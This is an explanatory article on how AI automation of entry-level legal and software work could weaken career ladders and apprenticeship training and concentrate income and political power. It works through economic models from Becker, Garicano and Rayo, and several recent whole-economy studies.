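# Loss of entry-level career ladders and long-run concentration of economic power under AI

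## Career ladders and the concern about their first rung

A career ladder is a sequence of jobs, each of which prepares and qualifies people for the next. Its first rung is the entry-level job, open to people with no experience in the occupation. Law, medicine, accounting, banking and software development train their senior people largely this way. People learn the theory at university, then do simple tasks for an employer as juniors, who are still acquiring the occupation's skills. Those who stay long enough become seniors, who have those skills and direct and check the work of juniors.

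AI systems can now do many of the simple tasks quickly and cheaply. Employers may therefore stop hiring juniors to do them, and if they do, it isn't obvious where the next generation of seniors will come from. Some people also worry that a small group of established experts and owners of capital will end up with most of the income and political influence. That conclusion depends on several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false.

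### Two products from one job

Corporate law is a good example because it is easy to see who pays for the training. *The Leadership Imperative* (Westfahl and Wilkins, 2017) describes a traditional arrangement in which law schools teach students to think like lawyers, firms turn them into lawyers, and corporate clients pay for it. A new associate (a salaried lawyer who is not yet a partner) starts with due diligence (checking a company's contracts and records before a deal) and discovery (the exchange of evidence before a trial). The rest of the work is legal research and first drafts. Goodwin's *Next-Generation Training Models* (2025) describes these repetitive tasks as the profession's apprenticeship.

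A litigator who started in 1999 recalls in the Daily Journal, a newspaper for lawyers, a room full of boxes of documents that associates read one at a time. Some spent two or three years doing this before anyone trusted them with more. *Move over, “Death of the billable hour”* (Engelland, 2026) reports that a partner at the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell, speaking at a legal technology conference, said most associates are lucky to get into court at all within seven years. Partners, by contrast, decide which argument to run, tell clients when a deal isn't worth the risk, and notice problems in drafts that look fine.

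The economist Luis Garicano writes in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that law firms charge $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. At the lower rate, 2,000 billed hours a year bring in $800,000, more than enough to cover the associate's salary. Nik Guggenberger, a law professor at the University of Houston, says in Axios' *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline* (2026) that junior work has always both earned money and trained juniors, and that automating it leaves them with nothing to train on. Engelland reports that at the law firm DLA Piper, due diligence on some financial contracts already takes two hours instead of 15 to 20.

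A programmer's path is similar, except that the work isn't billed by the hour. Beginners fix small bugs, write tests and add minor features, and a senior programmer reads each change and sends it back with comments. Some years later, they design the system and review other people's changes. Silicon Continent quotes a newspaper column about a technology company that had stopped hiring programmers below a mid-level grade, which usually requires three to seven years of experience, because AI tools could do the lower-level tasks. Such a company still needs experienced programmers, so it relies on other employers to have hired them earlier in their careers.

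Graduates can't learn judgment from a manual instead, partly because it depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that nobody can fully write down and that people learn by doing the work near someone who has it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell," a line the economist David Autor discusses in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. Polanyi's example was driving, which people can't learn just by studying the theory of how cars work, however thoroughly.

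None of this proves that the old routine was a good way to learn. The litigator in the Daily Journal is not sorry to see the boxes go, and is grateful to the mentors who offered an early way out of them through drafting briefs and interview memos. Much of the later argument depends on how much of the junior years was training and how much was just billing.

### Ports of entry

Many employers prefer to train and promote their own senior staff rather than hire them from outside. Doeringer and Piore gave the standard account of this practice in *Internal Labor Markets and Manpower Analysis* (1971). They defined an internal labor market as an administrative unit, such as a factory, in which rules and procedures determine pay and who does which job. Outsiders can enter only at certain posts, called ports of entry, and the firm fills the rest by promotion or transfer. A steel plant had few ports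 and long lines of promotion, while a garment factory had many ports. Doeringer and Piore worked mostly from blue-collar manufacturing, but they saw a strong parallel among managers, who joined large corporations as trainees or low-level supervisors and could climb to plant manager or beyond. They thought professionals resembled managers.

In their account, hiring standards at the port of entry moved with unemployment, the local supply of workers and competitors' wages, while promotions and layoffs followed fairly fixed rules about seniority and ability. If AI reduces the labor such a firm needs, the firm will tend to hire fewer beginners, because it can do that without breaking a promise to current employees.

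Ladders also make senior workers willing to train others, because they protect those workers from competition from below (Osterman and Burton 2005, *Ports and Ladders*). Without that protection, a worker who expects a trainee to take his job has a reason to teach badly. Ladders also discourage trained workers from leaving, since they would have to start at the bottom somewhere else.

Real careers fit the pure type only loosely. Osterman and Burton cite a study of one bank that found clear ladders, and wages sheltered from the outside market, but no well-defined ports of entry. They also complain that researchers have said almost nothing about small employers, although over half of American jobs in 1997 were in workplaces with fewer than 100 people. Lawyers and programmers often climb by changing employers, so the firm that trains them may not benefit from the training.

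### Becker's training problem

That difficulty is an old one. Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, trace it to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1912 that firms will train too little when workers can take their skills to another employer. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, gave the problem its modern form by separating general skill, which is worth as much to other employers as to the one that provided the training, from skill that is useful in one firm only. His bookkeeping for the training period is short:

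M + G = W + C

M is what the trainee could produce if nobody spent time on training, and W is the wage. C is the full cost of training: the teachers' time, the materials, and the output lost while the trainee learns. G is the firm's later gain, the present value of what the trained worker produces above the wage the firm then pays. In a competitive labor market, G is zero for perfectly general skills, because rival firms bid the trained worker's wage up to the full value of the work. The wage during training is then W = M − C, so trainees pay for their own training by accepting less than they could otherwise earn.

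In a hypothetical example, a beginner could produce $90,000 of work a year and costs $30,000 to train, so the firm breaks even at a wage of $60,000. If software then does most of the beginner's tasks at almost no cost, so that the beginner's own contribution is worth only $20,000, the break-even wage falls to minus $10,000, meaning the beginner would have to pay the firm. Apprentices in earlier centuries often paid fees to their masters, as Acemoglu and Pischke note, but few graduates have the money, and lenders hesitate to provide it against skills the borrower doesn't have yet.

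In this sense, routine work has covered the cost of training. Garicano calls the loss of that work the "AI-Becker problem". Firms used to hold back from training juniors because rivals might hire them away once trained, and will now hold back because juniors produce nothing of value while they learn. "Nothing" overstates the problem, because AI tools can also make a half-trained junior far more productive. Garicano's coauthor Luis Rayo, in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), describes the outcome as a race between the two effects.

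Becker's theory also implies that firms never pay for general skill, but evidence from German apprenticeships contradicts this. German apprentices follow a prescribed curriculum and sit an outside exam, so most of what they learn is general. In 1991 an apprentice cost a German firm almost DM 30,000 a year and produced work worth about DM 12,000, according to a survey that Acemoglu and Pischke use. Even on assumptions that make the cost look very small, firms with more than 500 employees lost around DM 7,500 a year on each apprentice. Acemoglu and Pischke conclude that real labor markets must differ from Becker's competitive one. If a firm can keep trained workers while paying them less than they produce, G is above zero, and the firm may go on training juniors at a loss.

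### The argument in five steps

The full concern runs like this:

1. **AI lowers entry-level hiring.** Software does the routine tasks for less than a beginner costs, so employers take on fewer beginners.
2. **Fewer people become senior.** With fewer juniors learning on the job, the supply of experienced people shrinks some years later.
3. **The remaining openings go disproportionately to the well-connected.** When places are scarce, family contacts, a prestigious degree or the means to work unpaid count for more.
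4. **Income and control shift to established seniors and owners of capital.** Scarce experts can charge more, and money that once paid juniors goes to the owners of firms and of AI systems.
5. **They turn this into political power that protects their position.** Wealth buys influence over taxes, licensing and competition rules, and those rules keep newcomers out.

### Early warnings, and an objection

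Step 2 predates the current technology. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, discussed control rooms and flight decks and reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Beane (2020; first published in 2019), in *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines*, made a similar argument after observing surgeons at 18 American teaching hospitals for two years. With a robot, the senior surgeon could do the whole operation alone and largely did, and a trainee would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes in four hours.

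The best-known forecast came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In May 2025 he said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He also made a claim similar to steps 4 and 5, that democracy's balance of power depends on the average person "having leverage through creating economic value". In a January 2026 essay, reported by Fortune (2026), he warned of personal fortunes "well into the trillions" and the political influence that would come with them. His argument does not depend on steps 2 and 3. If AI can do most work at every level, wealth concentrates whether or not anyone is climbing a career ladder. This makes his argument different from the one about blocked careers, and more drastic.

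His forecast has varied since then. In May 2026 he suggested that people whose jobs are 90% automated would expand the other 10%, but in June he again warned of lasting job losses, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen…*. US unemployment was 4.2% that June. Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he saw no significant effect on the American labor market so far, though hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI had softened.

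In an August 2025 interview, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services, dismissed the idea of replacing junior staff with AI (Devlin, 2025, *AWS Boss Calls Replacing Junior Staff With AI ‘Dumbest Thing I’ve Ever Heard’*). The Stack quotes him as saying that juniors are the cheapest people on the payroll and the keenest users of AI tools, and asking how a company would manage in ten years if nobody had learned anything. He stood by this in December, according to Rogelberg (2025), in *AWS CEO says replacing young employees with AI is ‘one of the dumbest ideas’*.

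If sensible companies agree with Garman's objection, step 1 fails, but if they don't, his ten-year question describes step 2. Becker's reasoning suggests why a company might agree with him and still stop hiring juniors. The whole industry bears the resulting shortage, while each firm saves money now and can hope to hire its senior staff from a competitor. Juniors' low cost per head also doesn't help them much if software is cheaper per task. Employers can cut the middle of a career ladder as well as the bottom. Amazon's own cuts that autumn, 14,000 jobs, fell mostly on middle managers, and its chief executive blamed culture rather than AI.

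### Where the chain could break

If each of the five steps has a 70% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has about a 17% chance. Each step needs separate evidence, and the kinds of evidence differ greatly.

Step 1 fails if cheaper legal work or software raises demand so much that firms want more juniors. Payroll records and job postings can show whether hiring fell. Finding the cause is harder, because interest rates and earlier over-hiring also affect hiring. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in occupations exposed to AI with the change in less exposed ones. It works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Unemployment rates by occupation, McCrory's main evidence, can miss graduates who never get a first job, the group that matters most here, because they have no previous occupation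 to be counted under.

Step 2 can fail even where step 1 holds. Most associates never make partner, so a firm could hire fewer of them, lose fewer along the way and end up with as many partners as before. Training might also get faster. The partner in Engelland's account hopes that AI will let associates lead a trial in year 10 instead of year 20. Experiments can test whether people who work with AI learn less, but they usually last only hours or weeks. Personnel records follow whole careers, but nearly all of those records are from before AI. Direct evidence will be slow to arrive because someone hired in 2023 on a ten-year path comes up for partnership in 2033.

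The weak point of step 3 is that a smaller intake need not be more privileged. Firms with few places might choose recruits through family contacts or through skills tests. Researchers can distinguish between these possibilities using data that link workers to their parents, or experiments that send employers matched applications differing only in the applicant's background.

The main tool for step 4 is economic modeling, which can identify the conditions under which senior workers gain from being scarce. They may not gain, because AI may later undercut them too, leaving only the owners of capital better off. National accounts show how much of a country's income goes to workers, but not which of these mechanisms changed that share.

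Step 5 moves from economics to history and political theory. Past societies that closed their paths to the top provide evidence of the whole sequence over decades, which no current dataset does. But there are few such societies, and they differ so much from one another and from the present that they are much better evidence of what is possible than of what is likely.

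## Models of the bargain between a junior and a senior

*Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) describes a bargain that avoids Becker's training problem even when juniors have no money. The junior works in exchange for training, and stays because there is more to learn. Unlike Acemoglu and Pischke's explanation of why firms train, this one holds even if trained workers can earn their full value elsewhere. However, the bargain gives the senior a reason to teach slowly.

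### Why the senior teaches slowly

*Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, starts with one senior and one junior. The senior can pass on any amount of knowledge at any speed and at no cost. The knowledge is general, the junior has no money and can't borrow, and neither side can make a promise that a court would enforce.

The senior gives away some knowledge at the start, because the junior would produce nothing without it. The senior then teaches the rest in installments and takes everything the junior produces in exchange. If the senior taught everything on the first day, the junior would have no reason to stay and hand over that output, so the senior would get nothing.

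Suppose a finished expert produces 1 unit of output a year, and let δ be today's value of a dollar due in a year. At 8% interest, δ is 1/1.08, or about 0.93. A junior with n years of training left can leave now and keep their current output every year from now on. Or they can stay, earn nothing for n years, and then keep an expert's output every year. The second income starts n years late, so it is worth δⁿ times an expert's career that starts today. The junior stays only if current output is no higher than that, and the senior teaches right up to the limit:

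output with n years left = δⁿ

Each year n falls by one, so output rises by 8%. The value of the junior's knowledge thus grows at the interest rate until the senior has nothing left to teach.

The length of training follows from the same formula. If training lasts n years in all, the first year's output is δⁿ. Later output grows at exactly the rate at which the senior discounts the future, so every year's payment is worth δⁿ at the start, and there are n of them:

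senior's gain = n × δⁿ

An extra year of training adds a payment but lowers the junior's starting output, which makes every payment smaller. At an interest rate of 8%, five years of training earn the senior 3.4 times an expert's annual output, 13 years earn 4.8 times and 25 years earn 3.7 times. A small extension raises the number of payments at the proportional rate 1/n and shrinks each payment at the rate −ln δ, where ln is the natural logarithm. The two effects balance when n = 1/(−ln δ). At that length n × ln δ = −1, so δⁿ = 1/e, where e is Euler's number. Whatever the interest rate, the senior therefore starts by giving away enough knowledge for the junior to produce 1/e, or about 37%, of an expert's output. Garicano and Rayo call this the 1/e rule.

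If an expert produces $200,000 a year and the interest rate is 8%, the junior produces about $74,000 in year 1, $100,000 in year 5 and $147,000 in year 10, then reaches $200,000 in year 14 and starts keeping it. The senior receives the junior's output for the first 13 years, which is worth $956,000 at the start. The delay loses output worth about $750,000, since in the model the senior could have taught everything on the first day. A senior who needed only to recover training costs of $300,000 could finish in two years. Training lasts longer when the junior is patient, because a patient junior will wait longer for the same reward. At 12% interest, which corresponds to a less patient junior, training would last nine years instead of 13.

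On this account, much of a long apprenticeship is spent on billable work rather than learning, but the evidence is anecdotal. Garicano and Rayo note that consulting firms train juniors as generalists, although the partners are usually specialists. People inside the firms say that nobody wants a junior to become good enough with one client to set up alone. Garicano and Rayo also cite a former litigator's complaint about 3,000-hour years spent on chores like changing the dates on documents. Real skills also take time to learn, which the model ignores. *Working to Learn* (Fudenberg, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2021) assumes that juniors can learn only by working. Even then, under the efficient contracts, the junior first learns as fast as possible, and the senior slows the learning only afterwards.

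A business dispute shows what can happen when the senior has nothing left to teach. In 1996 the French food company Danone set up a joint venture with Wahaha, a Chinese drinks maker that wanted its technology. By 2007 Wahaha could make the drinks without help, and Danone accused it of selling them through a parallel business. Although Danone owned 51% of the venture, it lost all its court cases in China.

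### Adding AI

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, put AI into this model. The senior now has to bring the junior past what AI can do before the first payment, but AI may also raise the output of a finished expert, which leaves more to sell. In the newest version of the paper, the expertise leverage ratio compares the two ends of the career:

expertise leverage ratio = output of a fully trained graduate ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

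An earlier draft by Garicano and Rayo used what AI produces on its own as the denominator. The two definitions give similar numbers if a junior who barely beats AI produces about as much as AI does.

Their main result is that training is at least as profitable as it was before AI whenever the ratio is above e. The 1/e rule explains why. The senior wants to start the junior at 1/e of a finished expert's output. If the ratio is above e, a junior at that level already outperforms AI, so the senior can carry on as before and training takes just as long. If the ratio, R, is below e, a junior at that level is no use to anyone and has to start higher. Output still grows at the interest rate, so it reaches the top sooner:

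years of training = ln R ÷ (−ln δ)

Training lasts as long as it did before AI when R equals e, because ln R is then 1. If R is 1, the senior has nothing left to sell and training has zero length.

Two hypothetical law practices, one in litigation and one in contract review, illustrate the difference. Both start from the $200,000 expert and 13 years of training. AI makes fully trained experts much more productive in litigation, but in contract review it mainly replaces the juniors' work. The figures use 8% interest and whole years.

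| Practice | Junior who just beats AI | Finished expert | Ratio | Years of training | Senior's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, before AI | – | $200,000 | – | 13 | $956,000 |
| Litigation, early AI | $80,000 | $300,000 | 3.75 | 13 | $1,434,000 |
| Litigation, better AI | $150,000 | $330,000 | 2.20 | 10 | $1,529,000 |
| Contract review, early AI | $125,000 | $200,000 | 1.60 | 6 | $756,000 |
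| Contract review, better AI | $150,000 | $200,000 | 1.33 | 3 | $476,000 |
| Contract review, strong AI | $175,000 | $200,000 | 1.14 | 1 | $185,000 |

With early AI, the litigation partner wants to start a junior at about $110,000, well above the $80,000 line, so training continues as before and everyone produces more. The contract-review partner can no longer start anyone at $74,000. A junior who starts at about $126,000 reaches $200,000 in six years, and each improvement in AI shortens that time further.

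In the second litigation row, the ratio is below e and training is still more profitable than before AI. So although training is safe above e, it doesn't necessarily fail below it. At a ratio of 2, a 6% rise in the finished expert's output makes up the senior's loss. At 1.2, that output would have to rise about 2.4-fold.

Shorter training benefits juniors, as long as somebody offers it. The contract reviewer becomes an expert after six years instead of 13 because the senior has less knowledge to hold back. But seniors may stop offering training when their gain no longer covers the initial cost of taking someone on. *AI and the Future of Talent*, a set of conference slides (Garicano, 2025), argues that training is most likely to collapse where this cost is high.

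Suppose it takes two years to train a graduate to outperform AI, and salary and supervision cost $150,000 a year. The firm earns nothing from the graduate in that time, so it has to make back about $300,000. With strong AI, it would make back only $185,000 from a graduate in contract review, so it stops hiring them. But a fully trained expert in contract review still produces $25,000 a year more than a junior who barely outperforms AI. If careers never end, as the model assumes, that difference alone is worth about $338,000, so the training would pay for itself if the firm could collect that gain.

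The calculation also credits juniors with everything they produce, including work that AI could do alone, but clients may refuse to pay for that part. In contract review with early AI, a fully trained expert could then sell only $75,000 of work a year. Training would again take 13 years, because the junior would start from almost nothing, and the senior's gain would fall to about $359,000. A long apprenticeship therefore isn't by itself a sign of a healthy career.

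### Wages and effort

Juniors in the basic model are unpaid until they finish training, but real juniors need a salary. In the example before AI, a wage of $60,000 a year would take about $512,000 of the senior's $956,000. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a firm can afford to pay juniors more than they produce early on, because it can recover the money by slowing the teaching later. If AI shortens the later years, the firm has less time to recover it.

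A wage floor can therefore determine whether a job exists. Suppose salary makes up $90,000 of the $150,000 annual cost of employing a graduate in contract review. If graduates could work unpaid for the first two years, the firm would spend $120,000 on each of them over that period, and it would gain from hiring them even with strong AI. But the law may forbid unpaid work, and most graduates couldn't pay their rent without a salary.

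Juniors can also compensate seniors for training by working very hard. In *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, Fudenberg and Rayo (2019) found that under the optimal contract the apprentice works for low or no wages and puts in more effort than is efficient. Some of that effort can go into tasks unrelated to the skill, and AI may take over those tasks too. A legal limit on one form of compensation tends to increase another. Since 2003, American medical residents have been limited to an average of 80 hours a week, and the model implies that hospitals will respond with longer residencies. Rayo told Kellogg Insight that it is better to limit both the hours and the length of training. Where AI has already left the senior with little to teach, though, a firm can't make up for lost hours by lengthening the apprenticeship.

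### Family money, contracts and AI teachers

Family money does less to speed up a junior's training when there is only one senior to learn from than when seniors compete. In the example before AI, the knowledge that the senior gives away at the start is worth about $993,000 to the junior over a career. A senior who sees that the junior has money can charge for this knowledge. Garicano and Rayo show that any sum up to that amount goes to the senior and does not speed up the training. Learning everything on the first day would cost $2.7 million. When seniors compete, in a simplified case with at most two training periods, even a small sum speeds up the teaching and leaves the junior better off.

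Once AI has made training unprofitable, much smaller sums can affect who gets trained. In contract review with strong AI, the firm would lose $115,000 on each graduate it trained. Parents who can cover that loss can buy their child a place that the firm no longer offers to anyone else. A student loan or public grant of the same size would open these places to others.

Enforceable contracts would solve the problem more directly. The senior could teach as fast as the junior could learn, and the junior could later repay the cost from an expert's income, so it would matter much less that AI had taken the junior work. Kellogg Insight describes one version in which trainees agree to work for lower pay for an extended period after they finish training. This ties them to one employer and secures only their side of the bargain, since a court can tell whether a trainee has left much more easily than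 whether a senior taught well.

If AI itself does the teaching, the effect depends on how far it can take a junior. Seniors can't sell what AI teaches for free, so they gain less from each junior, but firms save the cost of the first two years. In the strong-AI case, a graduate whom AI has already trained to the $175,000 level costs the firm almost nothing to take on, and the $185,000 is worth having again. Universities could also train graduates to that level, as Rayo suggests, though Garicano warns in Silicon Continent that the required level will keep rising. The result is worse if AI teaches nearly everything except the last, mostly tacit part of the skill. Seniors would then earn very little by teaching that part, and some would choose not to.

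All of these calculations assume that fully trained experts remain more valuable than AI. Garicano considers two ways that could change. Autonomous AI with expert knowledge could replace most experts, leaving only a few for the problems it can't solve. AI with the same knowledge that only gives advice could bring beginners close to expert level almost at once, making experience much less valuable. In both cases training shrinks because little is left worth learning, which is a different problem from failing to train successors to experts whom society still needs. In September 2025 Garicano judged that generative AI was still mostly at a basic level, but that judgment quickly became outdated.

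The model also follows only one senior and one junior. Ide's *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) studies how technology changes who learns from whom across the whole economy and how much the next generation of experts ends up knowing.

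## Models of the whole economy when junior work is automated

At least five recent models, including Ide's, follow an entire economy in which machines take over work that beginners used to do. In all of them, people who haven't started their careers yet can lose from this. The models differ on whether the damage passes after some years and whether a government could prevent it without hurting somebody else.

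### Replacing the seniors who leave

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, start from a head count. Next year's seniors are the current seniors who stay, plus the juniors who qualify and stay:

seniors next year = (1 − dh) × seniors + (1 − dl) × q × juniors

Here dh is the share of seniors who leave each year, dl is the share of juniors who leave, and q is a junior's chance of qualifying in a given year. The number of seniors holds steady when arrivals match departures, which means that dh × seniors = (1 − dl) × q × juniors. Rearranging this gives the ratio that a profession needs in the long run:

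juniors ÷ seniors = dh ÷ ((1 − dl) × q)

Suppose 10% of seniors and 20% of juniors leave each year, and each junior who stays has a 10% chance of qualifying as a senior that year. Keeping the number of seniors steady then takes 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1) = 1.25 juniors per senior. With 100 juniors and 80 seniors, for example, eight seniors leave each year and eight juniors replace them. If employers halve the number of juniors, only four qualify each year, and the number of seniors falls from 80 to 76 after one year, about 64 after five and 54 after ten, eventually approaching 40. But if AI also doubles the chance of qualifying, 50 juniors supply eight new seniors a year, and the number of seniors stays at 80.

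A fall in junior employment is therefore weak evidence of a coming shortage without a measure of how fast juniors qualify. Friebel and colleagues model only AI that speeds up learning or leaves it unchanged, but their formula also covers AI that slows it. If AI does the tasks juniors learn from and q falls to 5%, 100 juniors sustain only 40 seniors.

Productivity doesn't affect the long-run ratio of juniors to seniors. If AI makes people faster at their work without changing how they learn, a firm shaped like a pyramid, with more juniors than seniors, shrinks but stays a pyramid. Only faster learning can permanently turn it into a diamond, with fewer juniors than seniors.

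Junior employment can fall sharply during the transition, though. In the main version of the model, the amount of work is fixed, and firms hire juniors for whatever the seniors can't do. Say a junior does one task a day and a senior does two, so 100 juniors and 80 seniors do 260. If AI makes everyone 25% faster, those 260 tasks eventually need 80 juniors and 64 seniors, a cut of 20% for both groups. But at first the 80 existing seniors can do 200 of the tasks, and the other 60 are enough for only 48 juniors. Junior employment falls by more than half at once, recovers to about 73 after five years and ends up at 80. If AI made everyone 62.5% faster, the existing seniors could do all the work, and firms would employ no juniors for a year.

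Friebel and colleagues call the people who enter the job market during such a hiring freeze a "lost cohort". Few get jobs, so few learn the occupation. The next cohort benefits because seniors have become scarce and firms need juniors again. In a version of the model where juniors and seniors depend on each other's work, the few hired during the freeze earn unusually high pay once they are senior.

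Hiring can also swing. With the parameters of one simulation, junior employment falls from about 43 to less than 1, jumps to 40 in the next period, drops to 26 and then settles near 30. The swings occur because juniors take one period to qualify as seniors. Firms that hire almost no juniors are short of seniors one period later, so they hire many juniors and have too many seniors the period after that. If juniors learn fast enough and seniors are productive enough, the swings never die out.

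Each period in that simulation must last several years, since 79% of juniors qualify and 41% of seniors leave during it. With the yearly rates used above, swings would begin only if one senior did the work of more than 11 juniors. Professions in which everyone qualifies after the same number of years therefore seem more at risk of these swings than those in which people qualify gradually.

Firms in the model foresee the shortage but don't prevent it, even when seniors trained inside the firm are the most productive, because an extra junior costs more in wages now than the additional senior will be worth to the firm later. If cheaper services attract enough customers, new firms enter the market and have to hire juniors, since training seniors takes time. Hiring then booms first, and the freeze may follow when those juniors qualify.

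### The same jobs under weaker mentors

In the June 2026 version of *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, every novice still finds a job after automation, but growth slows anyway. Growth depends on which experts the novices work for, because each novice ends up with exactly the skill of their employer. Each expert employs several novices. The economy grows because the best experts each pass their skill on to more than one person, while the skill of the weakest experts dies out.

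In Ide's numerical example, an active expert employs 1.7 novices, so the best 59% of experts train the entire next generation. When machines take over some of the novices' tasks, an active expert needs only 1.2 novices. The best experts hire fewer novices, and the rest go to weaker experts who previously had none, so the top 83% now train the next generation. The average mentor is therefore worse, and the novices become worse mentors in turn.

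The formula for growth is short:

growth factor per period = (novices per expert)^θ

θ lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when exceptionally skilled experts are less rare. Ide sets it at 0.5, so growth falls from 30% per period to 10%. Output jumps by 68% at first, because machines do the tasks better than novices and more experts can now work. After that it loses 16% per period relative to the path without automation, and by the third period it is slightly below that path. The example's discount factor fits periods of ten years, which would put the reversal about 30 years after the machines arrive. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real economy.

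A market failure makes the problem worse. The best experts have more applicants than places, but novices, like the juniors in Garicano and Rayo's model, can't pay for a place with savings or loans, and wages can't fall below zero. An expert who replaces a novice with a machine therefore ignores part of what the place was worth to the novice. This can happen even when training is still profitable, which it may not be below Garicano and Rayo's threshold.

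Ide also describes a case in which automation speeds up growth. If machines save a top expert enough time to run three projects instead of two, that expert may employ more novices in total, even with fewer on each project. For this to happen, machines must be much better than novices, and the expert must spend less time supervising when machines do part of the work. If the novices' tasks still set the pace of a project, the expert saves no time. Automating tasks that teach novices nothing does no harm in any of these cases.

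The September 2025 version used a different model. Novices met several experts at random and copied the best one, unless they had a better idea of their own, and automation slowed growth by reducing the number of these meetings. Ide used this model to make a rough estimate for the United States. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks would lower annual growth in output per person by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would lower it by about 0.35 points. In the 30% case, slower growth offsets a one-time productivity gain of 7% within 20 years, and output in 2100 is about 14% lower than it would have been without AI.

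Ide said this was neither a formal calibration nor a forecast, and it left out anything AI might add to innovation. It also assumed that the lost entry-level work never comes back. If firms created new junior roles after 20 years, growth would return to its old rate, but the economy would never recover the knowledge it had failed to pass on. In the model by Friebel and colleagues, by contrast, a temporary gap in training does no permanent damage.

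### Careers that pay too late

Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, find a lasting loss without any market failure. In their model, people can borrow freely, every market is competitive, and nobody misjudges the future. Each person chooses between a traditional job with flat pay and a "modern" career, which pays little in junior years and more in senior ones. Automating junior tasks lowers early pay and raises later pay in the modern career, so fewer people choose it.

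Let α be the weight of senior work in production, and χ the cost of having a machine do one unit of junior work. Firms use the machines once χ is below 1 − α, and wages are then:

junior wage = χ

senior wage = α × ((1 − α) ÷ χ)^((1 − α) ÷ α)

With α = 0.6, firms start to automate when the cost falls below 0.40. The table covers a worker who spends 20 years as a junior and 20 as a senior. It counts each stage as one payment, and the last column discounts the senior wage over 20 years at a fixed 3% interest rate.

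| Cost of automation | Junior wage | Senior wage | Total pay | Value at the start of the career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.732 |
| 0.36 | 0.360 | 0.644 | 1.004 | 0.716 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.952 | 1.152 | 0.727 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 1.512 | 1.612 | 0.937 |

When the cost falls from 0.40 to 0.36, total pay rises by 0.4%, but the worker loses 0.040 now and gains 0.044 only 20 years later, so the career is worth about 2% less at its start than before. Even halving the cost to 0.20 doesn't quite make up for the wait.

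The people who turn away from the career then produce less over their lives. Someone who finds the two paths equally attractive must earn more in total on the modern one, because the money comes later. At 3% interest and before automation, that person would earn about 2.12 over a modern career and 2.00 in traditional jobs, so choosing traditional jobs lowers their lifetime output by about 6%. If machines cost only just below 0.40, they save almost nothing, and this loss is bigger than the saving. At 0.36 the result depends on how many people are close to indifferent, and if machines are cheap enough, output always rises.

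The loss is delayed, and output rises at first, because the economy still has all the seniors who trained under the old wages. These seniors gain the most, since they get the higher senior wage without having accepted the lower junior one. Any policy that prevents the long-run loss has to hurt someone, most obviously these seniors. Asriyan and colleagues point out that a government might still want such a policy to redistribute income. If machines take over senior tasks instead, pay shifts toward the early years and the career becomes more attractive.

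They tested the mechanism on industrial robots, using American census data from 1970 to 2020. For each industry, they measured whether the jobs most exposed to robots in 1980 belonged mainly to younger or older workers. They then used a difference-in-differences comparison, holding each industry's total exposure to robots constant. Employment fell by about an additional 10% for each standard deviation by which exposure was more skewed toward younger workers. The average age of workers in those industries also rose, and individual pay grew faster from year to year. The employment result held when they used a separate measure of exposure to robots and when they used 1990 as the starting year.

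This is useful evidence that it matters whose tasks machines take. But employment would also fall and the workforce age if firms wanted fewer beginners, so the test doesn't show that workers turned away from these careers. A comparison between industries also can't show whether national output fell. In the model fitted to the US economy, robots could do 21% of junior tasks and 6% of senior tasks. At a realistic cost saving of 30%, they raise output by about 2.6%. The gain would have been 3.5% if workers had chosen careers by total pay, so waiting for later pay reduces the gain by about a quarter but does not turn it into a loss.

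### Getting stuck with little learning

In the model by Asriyan and colleagues, each technology leads to one long-run outcome. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, find that the same technology at the same price can lead to two. Workers in their model learn faster when people, rather than machines, do a wider range of tasks:

learning rate = δ × (all tasks − automated tasks)

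δ is the strength of learning on the job. Managers are former workers, and they create new tasks with the help of the same technology that automates old ones. Skilled managers create more of them, which gives the next generation of workers more to learn from.

Fast and slow learning each lead to a pattern that sustains itself. If learning is fast, people remain workers for a long time because their skills are still growing. Skilled labor is then plentiful and fairly cheap, so firms automate less. When these workers become managers, they are good at the job and create many new tasks. If learning is slow, people have little reason to wait, so they become managers almost immediately. Workers are then scarce and expensive, so firms automate more, and the new managers create few tasks because they have learned very little.

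Cheaper technology widens the gap between the two outcomes by speeding up learning where it is already fast and slowing it where it is slow. If the price falls far enough, the economy can end up with machines doing every existing task and nobody learning on the job. Afrouzi and colleagues call this a human-capital trap. An economy in the trap has powerful technology but gains little from it.

Owners have little financial reason to change course, because in the numerical example their profits are nearly the same either way. Firms in the low-learning economy make extra money by automating more tasks, but they lose about as much because there are fewer tasks to profit from, so workers bear almost the whole loss. A single firm can't fix the problem, since its workers' skills are general and it controls only a tiny part of the industry's work. A single worker can't get more training by accepting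 a lower wage, as Becker's theory allows, because learning depends on what the whole industry automates.

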